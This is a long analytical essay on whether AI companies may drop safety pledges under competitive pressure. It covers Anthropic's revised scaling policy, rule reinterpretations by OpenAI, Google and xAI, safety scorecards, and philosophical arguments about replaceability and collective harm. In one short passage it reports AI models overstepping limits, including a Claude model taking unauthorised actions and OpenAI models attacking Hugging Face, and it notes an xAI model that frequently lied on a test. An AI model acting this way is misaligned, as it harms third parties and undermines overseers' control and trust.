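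Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company dropped the promise because it expected to lose its lead by keeping it, though this had not yet happened.

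The current version contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
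| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a high bar, meaning roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress. The table omits the case in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. Competition is most intense in that situation, which is also when the old pledge would have benefited everyone else most.

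### Kaplan, Karnofsky and the critics

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument is about consequences. He sees no point in a promise to pause because a pause by one company would not make the world safer.

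Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy and had helped develop the original idea at METR, presented the rewrite mainly as a way to fix design faults. He had wanted it for about a year. One fault was that some requirements were out of reach. Protecting a model against the best-resourced states might require a years-long pause, and security researchers at RAND had judged their highest level of protection impossible to achieve at present.

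The pledge also encouraged self-deception. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rules would have required a ruinous slowdown, so its staff were under what Karnofsky called "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he did not want to keep relying on them to resist that pressure.

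Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would serve as a warning to others. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could remain this uncertain for a long time, and if it stopped work during that period, others might think it was raising a false alarm. Karnofsky also thought that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In the two-firm example, these are the firms that lose little in a disaster and hurry whatever their rival does.

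Kaplan's argument would fail without competition, because a pause by the only developer would stop the dangerous work altogether. Even the case for learning from experience depends heavily on competition. Karnofsky's point about self-deception would still partly hold, since a company without competitors would lose revenue by declaring its model dangerous, though it would not fall behind. The point about unattainable security would mostly no longer apply, because a monopolist could take the years it needed to secure its models.

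Critics have challenged Anthropic's defence that it was under competitive pressure on several grounds. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the AI companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. On this view, Anthropic cannot use that pressure as an excuse, because the industry, including Anthropic, could have removed it by turning its voluntary promises into law and chose not to.

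Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the outcome was predictable. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate anything else. Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate and much thinner document to satisfy California's AI safety law instead of submitting the RSP, so that only vague promises became legally binding while the detailed ones stayed voluntary.

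Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think it better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to keep a promise it would break, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they object convincingly that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. Neither commitment would have slowed it much, so competition does not explain why it made neither. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

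Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread belief that it had bound itself to pause. That concession matters more than what the footnotes technically allowed, since people who joined or defended the company partly because of the pledge had relied on the ordinary meaning of its words.

### Rules that companies read narrowly

A company can also keep a written rule but release a model without following it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has collected such cases, and Gallagher describes three from 2025 and 2026.

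| Company | Its own rule | What it did | How it explained this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex at that level, while acknowledging that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that could also act alone over long periods |
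| Google | New risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance | Released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and pointed to the earlier model's evaluations | The mode ran on the older model, and additional tests had confirmed that it was safe |
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week after publishing the rule, released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

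The Midas Project campaigns on these issues, and OpenAI and Google dispute its reading of their rules. The xAI case is the hardest to defend, because the limit was a plain number and the company passed it within days. None of the three companies gave competition as its reason. Gallagher infers it from a pattern of companies setting commitments aside when they conflict with a release. That is plausible, but a company with no rivals might also release a finished product rather than delay it over a disputed sentence in its rules.

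Gallagher's cases show that a company can reinterpret a rule with little public notice, a weakness that the public argument over Anthropic tends to hide. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and anyone could compare the old text with the new. OpenAI reinterpreted a rule on page 29 of its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders would learn of it only if somebody read that far. No independent body can settle a dispute over such a reinterpretation before the model is released.

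### Restraint that cost something

Companies have also shown restraint that they could have avoided. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had its own breach, in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, linked the pace of the company's work to new safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Anthropic also kept refusing to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost Pentagon business as a result.

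Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. Companies have selfish reasons to slow down after an accident, but Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when a company has strong reasons to show investors that it is moving fast.

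*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other projects. Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run. It estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the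 postponed run can use those improvements when it starts.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, although it sounds more modest. If it stayed in force while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next, so its effect can accumulate. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

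Anthropic wanted better security and alignment for one model, and six weeks may be enough to make some progress on these even if, as Lifland estimates, the delay barely changes when powerful AI arrives. But the estimate makes it harder to treat the delay as a great sacrifice. If Anthropic's research continued at nearly full speed, the company may have lost less than six weeks' ground to its rivals.

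The delay is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's argument. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic unilaterally held back a training run while competitors were still advancing rapidly, which was stricter than its policy required. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gave no threshold or test for reaching that belief, so staff and outsiders cannot hold the company to this statement as they could to the old pledge.

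### Scorecards

Individual cases can mislead because critics and companies choose the ones that suit them. Several groups have tried to score the companies' conduct more systematically.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models with outside experts, protecting model files and marking AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme based on these commitments to grade each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. On protecting model files, the average was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

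Those scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. A company might guard its files well but say little about how, which is sometimes sensible in security. Still, the commitments were public, and outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check.

The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, they assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) received a D or D−. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people, no company scored above a D. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

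Neither scorecard measures competition, but xAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, researchers and chips, and the graders placed them more than a full grade apart. Even allowing for differences in what they disclose, companies under the same competitive pressure evidently have some choice about how careful to be. All the companies did badly on existential safety, and the shared pressure may explain more there, but the reason may also be that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

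*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks directly at competition. It uses the term "ethics suppression" to describe a company that has ethical oversight but lets it have little practical effect on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. Suppression can happen even when the reviewers are sincere. They may have only an advisory role, or too little time between a finished model and its launch date. Responsibility may also be so divided among legal, policy, security and product teams that nobody can stop a release.

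Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes, and found that reviewers had reduced authority, concerns did not reach decision-makers, and there was urgency to launch. Frimpong concludes that stronger competition can weaken ethical oversight even in companies with established programmes. The study is a qualitative case study and assigns no scores. All four companies were chosen because they face intense competition, so the study has no comparison with a company under less pressure, and public disputes provide more evidence of where oversight failed than of where it worked. The study helps to show how pressure could weaken ethical oversight inside a firm, but it cannot establish how often that happens or how much of it competition causes.

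### Pressure, learning or a change of mind

A company may drop a promise because rivals made it too hard to keep, because experience showed that it worked badly, or because its leaders no longer believe in the value behind it. Pressure from rivals can at best excuse the decision, and the company still has a reason to restore the promise as soon as it can. Evidence that the promise worked badly can justify dropping it. A change of mind among the leaders is not an excuse by itself, and it justifies the decision only if their new view is right.

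A company's own explanation for a change is weak evidence, because it looks best if it says it learned something, worse if it admits to pressure, and worst if it admits it didn't care. Timing helps somewhat: loosening a rule just before a model would break it, or just after a rival's launch, suggests pressure, while a change that follows a failed safeguard or a surprising test result looks more like learning. Anthropic's rewrite is hard to classify this way. It came before the situation it was meant to address, but at a time when the company's leaders thought models might reach the higher thresholds within two years.

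The direction of changes over several years is better evidence of whether a company is learning or giving in to pressure. A company that is learning should sometimes find its rules too lax and tighten them even when that is burdensome, while a company under pressure will mostly loosen the burdensome rules and add ones that demand little. Anthropic's new reports and roadmap are far less of a burden than a pause would be. But the delay of its next model was a new restriction that took real time, and the company adopted it without being forced to by an incident.

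Internal records would reveal more about why a company revised a policy than any public text. Minutes and drafts could show whether the people revising it discussed a safeguard's failures or a competitor's release date, and whether they considered easy-to-adopt replacements such as the board approval that Williams and Freund proposed. Regulators and courts can demand such records, and former employees can testify about them.

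The best evidence would come from how companies act when competitive pressure eases. If rivals accepted the same binding limits and Google still did not restore its pledge on weapons, that would suggest its leaders had changed their minds. Anthropic has said in advance what it would do under less pressure. If it had a highly capable model and a clear lead, it would have to delay until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, but Anthropic would itself judge whether it had a clear lead.

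## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

Long before AI, people argued, as Kaplan does, that stopping helps nobody while others carry on. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa made much the same argument.

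The argument has three steps:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. So my refusal would change nothing.
3. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

Glover points out that if "someone else would do it anyway" is a good defence, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse. Someone else is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, and most of us would not take the argument seriously from a person who did either. Yet the mistake in the argument is difficult to find, especially for someone who thinks only consequences matter.

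### How complete is replacement?

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients, so taking it did not save 100 lives. The organisation also used the idea to partly defend taking harmful jobs. It took much of this back in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and apologised for being slow to correct people who misused the argument.

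Its main correction is that replaceability shows only that your true effect is smaller than it looks, not that it is close to zero. Even half of a great harm can be a great harm. If you turn the job down, the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. If it does, it will be hiring its second choice, who will probably do the job less well. That person also leaves or turns down another job, which has further effects that are hard to trace.

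Economics helps a little in estimating the size of the discount. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) estimates how many extra jobs are created when one more person enters an occupation. In a competitive market, the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers go elsewhere. The result is between zero and one extra job, and exactly half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly to the wage change. It is about zero where the number of places is fixed, as in medical schools, and probably under a half in banking and consulting, because people there can easily move to other industries.

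In very specialised work the figure may be close to one. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn describes "threshold hiring", in which a firm takes every qualified person it can find. The trading firm Jane Street hires this way, so nobody else is hired in place of a qualified person who declines to join.

Senior AI researchers are probably hard to replace, since few people have experience training the largest models. An engineer who maintains a frontier company's billing system is much easier to replace. Both could become more replaceable, however. If companies automate AI research, they may eventually be able to replace an engineer who resigns with a model she helped to build.

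### What is seven hours worth?

Suppose a company can absorb most resignations, but every tenth one delays its project by 30 days. An engineer who has no idea how many colleagues will leave has a 10% chance of causing that delay, so her departure delays the project by three days on average. If the company immediately replaces nine in ten of the engineers who leave with equally good ones, the average falls to 0.3 days, or about seven hours.

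Glover warns that we tend to dismiss an effect because the problem is huge, when we should ask how much the effect matters in its own right. Saving one person in a famine matters even though the famine goes on. Seven hours may likewise matter, even though they seem trivial in a project that takes a year.

The value of a seven-hour delay depends on how much harm it would prevent. Suppose the system might cause a disaster that would kill a million people, and each extra day of preparation lowers the chance of this by one in 100,000. Each day then saves ten lives on average, and seven hours saves about three. Most people would think saving three lives is worth changing jobs. If each day lowers the chance by only one in 100 million, the engineer's departure saves 0.003 lives on average, and she could reasonably give more weight to her family's income.

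Delaying a launch also delays the danger by less time, because research continues in the meantime. If a six-week launch delay postpones the danger by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic, the seven hours shrink to 20 to 30 minutes, and the three lives to about 0.2. These figures may be too low, since a company also loses the future research of an engineer who resigns.

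Delay has drawbacks too. If the system would save ten lives a day by speeding up medical research, a day's delay would lose as many lives as a day's delay saves in the more worrying example. Anyone who counts small chances of great harm must count small chances of great benefit in the same way.

So a tiny expected effect matters when the stakes outweigh what a person would give up by refusing and there is good reason to think refusing makes things better overall. Engineers already think this way about physical safety. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Ignoring every risk that small would soon lead to a catastrophe, because the reactor has so many parts and runs for so many days.

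### Beans, bullets and chickens

A person's effect may count even if it is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their entire lunch.

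Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility, and it does not apply where there is a sharp threshold, such as in an election. If a candidate wins by 1,000 votes, my vote made no difference to the result, even though it was a thousandth of the margin.

Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" has shaped most of the later debate. The mistakes are crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves, ignoring what sets of acts do together, and ignoring small chances, small effects or imperceptible effects.

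Correcting the mistake about shares supports the replaceability argument. Suppose five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. The fifth rescuer's help saved nobody, so if she could have saved somebody else single-handedly, she should have done that instead. Crediting each rescuer with five lives would make her decision to stay seem justified. An engineer deciding whether to join a fully staffed safety team should likewise ask what the team would achieve without her.

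Judging an act only by its own effects is a mistake, and this counts against the argument that someone else would build it anyway. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we look at each shot alone, it seems that neither person harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit's solution is that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

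In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky asks why someone whose act changes nothing can't deny that it is one of the acts that together cause the harm. Parfit tried to define this group of acts more precisely, but later admitted that his principles left out the acts he wanted to include.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to manage without sets. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Buying one chicken has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. On average, your purchase causes one chicken to suffer. The size of the crate does not matter, because a bigger crate makes the chance smaller but the order proportionally larger. The same calculation gives the engineer's average delay of three days.

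Kagan accepts that this works only if you do not know how many other people will buy. Suppose you know that the butcher will sell exactly 66 chickens today without you, and that he won't order more until he has sold 75. Buying the 67th then causes no extra suffering, so a consequentialist has no objection. Someone who says "they would build it anyway" is in effect claiming similar knowledge. But an engineer rarely knows that her company would fill her post at once, with someone just as good, and that no deadline would slip.

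Kagan and Nefsky disagree about harder cases, in which no single act seems to make a difference. In one example, a torture machine has a thousand switches, each operated by a different person. One switch raises the current so little that the victim cannot feel it, but all thousand together cause agony. Kagan argues that this description must be false. The victim would report no pain with no switches on. If he could never feel the difference made by one more switch, he would also report no pain with one on, or two, and so on up to a thousand. Since he is in agony at a thousand, at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks operating that switch.

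This resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains of sand into a heap, yet enough grains make one. Many people would rather say that "heap" is vague than that one particular grain makes the heap. Nefsky holds that we cannot rule out cases in which an individual act makes no difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* agrees with her and calls Kagan's approach untenable. But *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many of the acts make very small differences or a few make large ones.

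Nefsky (2016) does not think this makes the torturers innocent. She says in *Featured Philosop-her* that an act can help bring about an outcome without affecting whether it happens, as long as the act makes real progress towards the outcome and is not superfluous.

That distinction is useful for AI because "my part is tiny" and "someone else would have done my part" are different defences. The torturer with one switch adds almost nothing to the harm. An engineer who designs the training method for a dangerous model may have done a large part of the work, even if a colleague would have designed the same method a week later. On Nefsky's account, the engineer's work still seems to count as progress towards the harm.

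### Can an act be wrong if it changes nothing?

If another developer would fully replace one that held back, many consequentialists would accept the argument. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) considers a case in which everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever you do, and concludes that holding back would be pointless and that the others are at fault.

Most other moral theories disagree, at least about serious harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first, even though he would die anyway, because you would be the one who killed him.

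Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help answer the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. If we describe the weapons scientist's choice fully, the question becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. If we leave out what others will do, we get a different answer but may get terrible advice. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if everyone did, and an enemy that had kept its weapons might then destroy it.

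A non-consequentialist theory does not automatically solve the problem either. Nefsky argues that if adding a pint of water to a relief cart does nothing for the thirsty, a virtuous person has no reason to add it and might think it wasteful. The bullet in the hitman example, by contrast, does kill someone. The case against doing replaceable work is therefore strongest when the work is a direct and serious wrong, such as deceiving customers about a known danger, and weaker when it contributes remotely to a risk.

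### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a replaceable worker in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older man replies that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. This is partly why he wants George to take the job.

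A utilitarian seems bound to say that George should accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams wrote that many of us would wonder whether that could possibly be the right answer.

His explanation was that the utilitarian answer attacks George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and the convictions around which they have built their lives, rather than honesty or a wish to keep one's hands clean. Utilitarianism holds George as responsible for what he lets the other chemist do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons then becomes one more preference to add to the total, and he must set it aside whenever other people's plans tip the total against it. In a race, this means that a more reckless rival strengthens the case for George to help make the weapons he opposes.

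Glover replied by discussing Williams's companion case, in which a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one captive himself, the soldiers will let the others go. Glover thinks he should do it. He argues that people can decide a strong moral feeling is mistaken without losing their sense of who they are. Someone revolted by experiments on animals, for example, may think about the medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. The strength of a feeling is also not proof that it is a moral insight, since an atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning. Williams's view seems to require that doing harm is in itself worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen, which Glover also doubts.

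He adds that we easily confuse judging an act with judging a person. If Jim could not bring himself to shoot, we might admire the trait that stopped him and still think he made the wrong choice. We would admire him less if he explained that, after reading an article by Bernard Williams, he had chosen to preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

But Glover's reply works better for Jim than for George. Jim would certainly save nineteen people, while George would only put a reluctant chemist in the job instead of an eager one. Glover himself lists reasons a scientist in George's position might do more good by refusing. He could look for more useful research, which the other applicant might never do. His refusal might make colleagues think less well of weapons work, and he could campaign against it without looking hypocritical. If he took the job to slow the research, he would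 have to work badly on purpose and hide this from everyone around him. A consequentialist can defend an occasional lie much more easily than years of deception, which may spread to the rest of a person's life.

But none of this guarantees that George should refuse. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work might do better, on balance, to accept.

One person's refusal can also encourage others to refuse. Glover compares this to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. He calls such effects spirals, and nobody knows in advance how many people it takes to start one. A resignation that delays a project by only seven hours might matter much more if it leads two colleagues to leave too. Glover writes that acts of moral independence help to "create a climate where social pressures are less".

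### Responsibility for what a group does

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz offers a way to hold people responsible without showing that they made a difference. Nefsky explains Kutz's view with an example of two people having a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a bed of flowers and ruins the flowers. The one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but still owes the gardener an apology and perhaps some money, because the two were having the picnic together.

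Kutz argues that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project. Each is then an "inclusive author" of what the group does and can be accountable for its results. This account fits a frontier AI company well, because the people who prepare the data, write the training code and run the computers all intend to help produce a model. If the model causes serious harm, an engineer cannot disown that harm because the company could have hired someone else, any more than someone who brought the drinks to a picnic with friends can deny taking part because another friend could have brought them.

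But a person can be accountable for a harm without having acted wrongly, as the picnic shows. Unlike the picnicker, an engineer may be able to foresee the harm, but Nefsky doubts that authorship alone could then make it wrong to join the project if the engineer's part really had no effect. She also notes that many collective harms involve no shared project. Drivers damage the climate together, for example, but they don't drive to further a common goal.

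Competing AI companies are more like the drivers than the picnickers. OpenAI and Anthropic both add to the pressure to hurry, but neither intends to do its part in a joint race, so Kutz's account fits colleagues better than rivals. Katz's argument could apply to both. It holds that a person who buys a product made through wrongdoing contributes causally to the wrong, and can be complicit in it, even if there are so many other buyers that one purchase makes no difference. If Katz is right, a company can be complicit in a dangerous race without sharing any aim with its competitors.

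### An engineer

People in and around the field disagree about how much it should matter to an engineer that someone else could do the same work. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, the designer Andy Matuschak (2023) worried about building new reading software on top of large AI models. Someone told him, "you're just not that important!" Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but he also had admirers who might copy his work and attract more investment to AI. He decided to publish AI-based work only if he expected it to benefit society significantly, and to avoid projects likely to displace many jobs, including self-driving cars.

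*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to join a frontier company. It argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none is on course to make it safe. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* treats such jobs as an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that some roles could do substantial harm and that the overall effect is hard to assess.

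An engineer's role probably matters more than the company's name. Someone who openly joins to test models for dangerous abilities does not have to pretend, as George would, to support work she opposes. Someone who joins to make models more capable might reasonably discount the harm if many equally good people applied. But she should first ask the employer what it would do if she declined, as 80,000 Hours recommends. Even if a colleague would do the same, that does not excuse a direct wrong, such as hiding a failed safety test at a manager's request.

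### A chief executive

A board can replace its chief executive, but the new one may make different decisions. The labour-market estimates are little help in this case because they concern one worker among many.

Suppose a chief executive wants to delay a model by 60 days for further testing. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the board will dismiss her, in which case her successor will release the model after ten days. The expected delay is then 35 days, more than a hundred times the engineer's 0.3. Even if the board would replace her, that alone is a weak reason not to try.

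Chief executives also have a much bigger audience. Glover remarks that most people's refusals attract little notice, but that someone like Bertrand Russell breaking with what everyone else was doing could matter enormously. If the head of a frontier company resigned over safety, rivals, journalists and legislators would hear about it. The same visibility makes an executive's decision to carry on more harmful, because it weakens any norm against carrying on. In Bartling and Özdemir's experiments, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway had more influence where no clear norm existed.

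### A company

In one respect a company is easier to replace than its staff. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its researchers would find work at other AI companies, its customers would switch to competing models, and its suppliers would sell their chips to someone else. A rival could release a model similar to Anthropic's within months.

Withholding a model can still matter even if a rival would build a similar one a few months later. If a company with a three-month lead withholds a model that criminals would use for cyberattacks, it prevents up to three months of attacks and gives people time to repair their software. But if the danger is a single irreversible disaster that is just as likely whenever somebody builds the system, waiting three months only postpones it. Companies that see themselves as careful also stress a separate question, whether the rival would build the system more carelessly.

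A company's choice also affects what its rivals do. When an engineer resigns, her replacement is usually responding to a job advertisement, not to her reasons for leaving. But frontier companies watch one another, and a pause by one might lead the others to slow down, as in the Chicago race model, or to take advantage of it, as Karnofsky expects some would. He may be right, but his forecast concerns a few particular companies, each of which will decide partly based on what Anthropic does.

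"They would build it anyway" is an odd defence when two companies both use it. In an assurance game, each company hurries only because it expects the other to hurry, so each forecast is correct only because the other company has made the same one. Like Parfit's two gunmen, each can say that the harm would have happened without it, but the people harmed can still blame both.

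## Does a duty lapse when rivals ignore it?

A company may accept that its restraint would do some good but still object to being the one that loses by it. On this view, a norm is a bargain between competitors, and no company has a duty to keep it once the others have stopped.

### Athens, Melos and the prince

A few sceptics went further and doubted that right and wrong constrain rivals much at all. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral, and demanded that it submit. In the historian Thucydides' account of the negotiations, written as a dialogue, the Athenian envoys do not pretend to be in the right. They tell the Melians that justice is an issue only between equals, and that otherwise the stronger side does what it can and the weaker side has to bear it. They add that everyone rules wherever they can, and that the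 Melians would do the same if they had the power. The Melians refused to surrender, and after a siege the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured and sold the women and children into slavery.

Athens's claim that "you would do the same" is a prediction, like the forecast that lorry drivers will skip their rest breaks, and it does not make killing the Melians permissible. It also matters that Athens was competing with Sparta, not with the Melians it killed. The rivalry gave Athens its motive, because its envoys worried that sparing an independent island would make Athens look weak to the cities it ruled.

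The Melians had warned Athens that it had an interest in preserving appeals to fairness, because it might need to make them if it ever fell. A decade later Athens lost its fleet. According to the historian Xenophon, nobody in the city slept that night, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians.

In the fifteenth chapter of *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli argues that someone who tries to be good in everything will soon come to ruin among so many people who are not. A prince who wants to keep his state must therefore know "how to do wrong" and do it when necessary. Machiavelli still calls it wrong, however. He grants that everyone would praise a prince who had all the virtues, and denies only that a prince can have them all and keep his state. A chief executive who followed his advice might keep her company in the lead, but she could not use it to show that she had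 a right to act that way.

### Hobbes and the danger of going first

Thomas Hobbes built a moral argument on the same danger. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people living under no power strong enough to keep the peace. Even those content with what they have may need to strike first, since they cannot tell who is about to attack them. Hobbes calls this a war of everyone against everyone, meaning a constant readiness to fight, whether or not anyone is fighting.

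People can use reason to find rules for escaping this condition, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. They should seek peace where they have any hope of it. They should give up as much of their freedom to harm others as they want others to give up, provided the others are willing too. They should keep their agreements. Other laws forbid cruelty, arrogance and ingratitude.

In the book's fifteenth chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes says these laws always bind *in foro interno*, in a person's conscience, so everyone must sincerely want people to follow them. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, only where there is enough security that others will follow them too. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". The laws are meant to keep people alive, so they cannot require anyone to bring about their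 own destruction.

This is a much better argument than "everyone does it", because it explains why a rival's conduct should matter. But it is narrow, since Hobbes writes of certain ruin, which is much worse than losing market share. The duty that remains in conscience is also demanding, since he requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to make it safe for everyone to follow the laws. He thinks a person who breaks the laws despite having enough assurance that others will follow them is choosing war.

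Hobbes makes it a duty to seek a common authority because promises alone will not bring peace. Whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the other side will follow, and words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people fear punishment. Where nobody can enforce an agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void. So anyone who sincerely wants peace must want somebody with the power to enforce it. Hobbes also requires people in a dispute to accept an arbitrator, because nobody is fit to judge their own case, and nobody has to trust a judge who profits if one side wins. By that standard, an AI company should not judge whether its rival's safeguards are good enough.

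A company that relies on Hobbes therefore has to work for rules that would make slowing down safe, not just say it would slow down if the others did. If it says in public that slowing down is unsafe but lobbies in private against enforcing such rules, it breaks the part of Hobbes's law of nature that still binds it.

### The fool's objection

Hobbes attributes an objection to a character he calls the fool, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him, especially when the gain is so great that he would no longer need to fear anyone.

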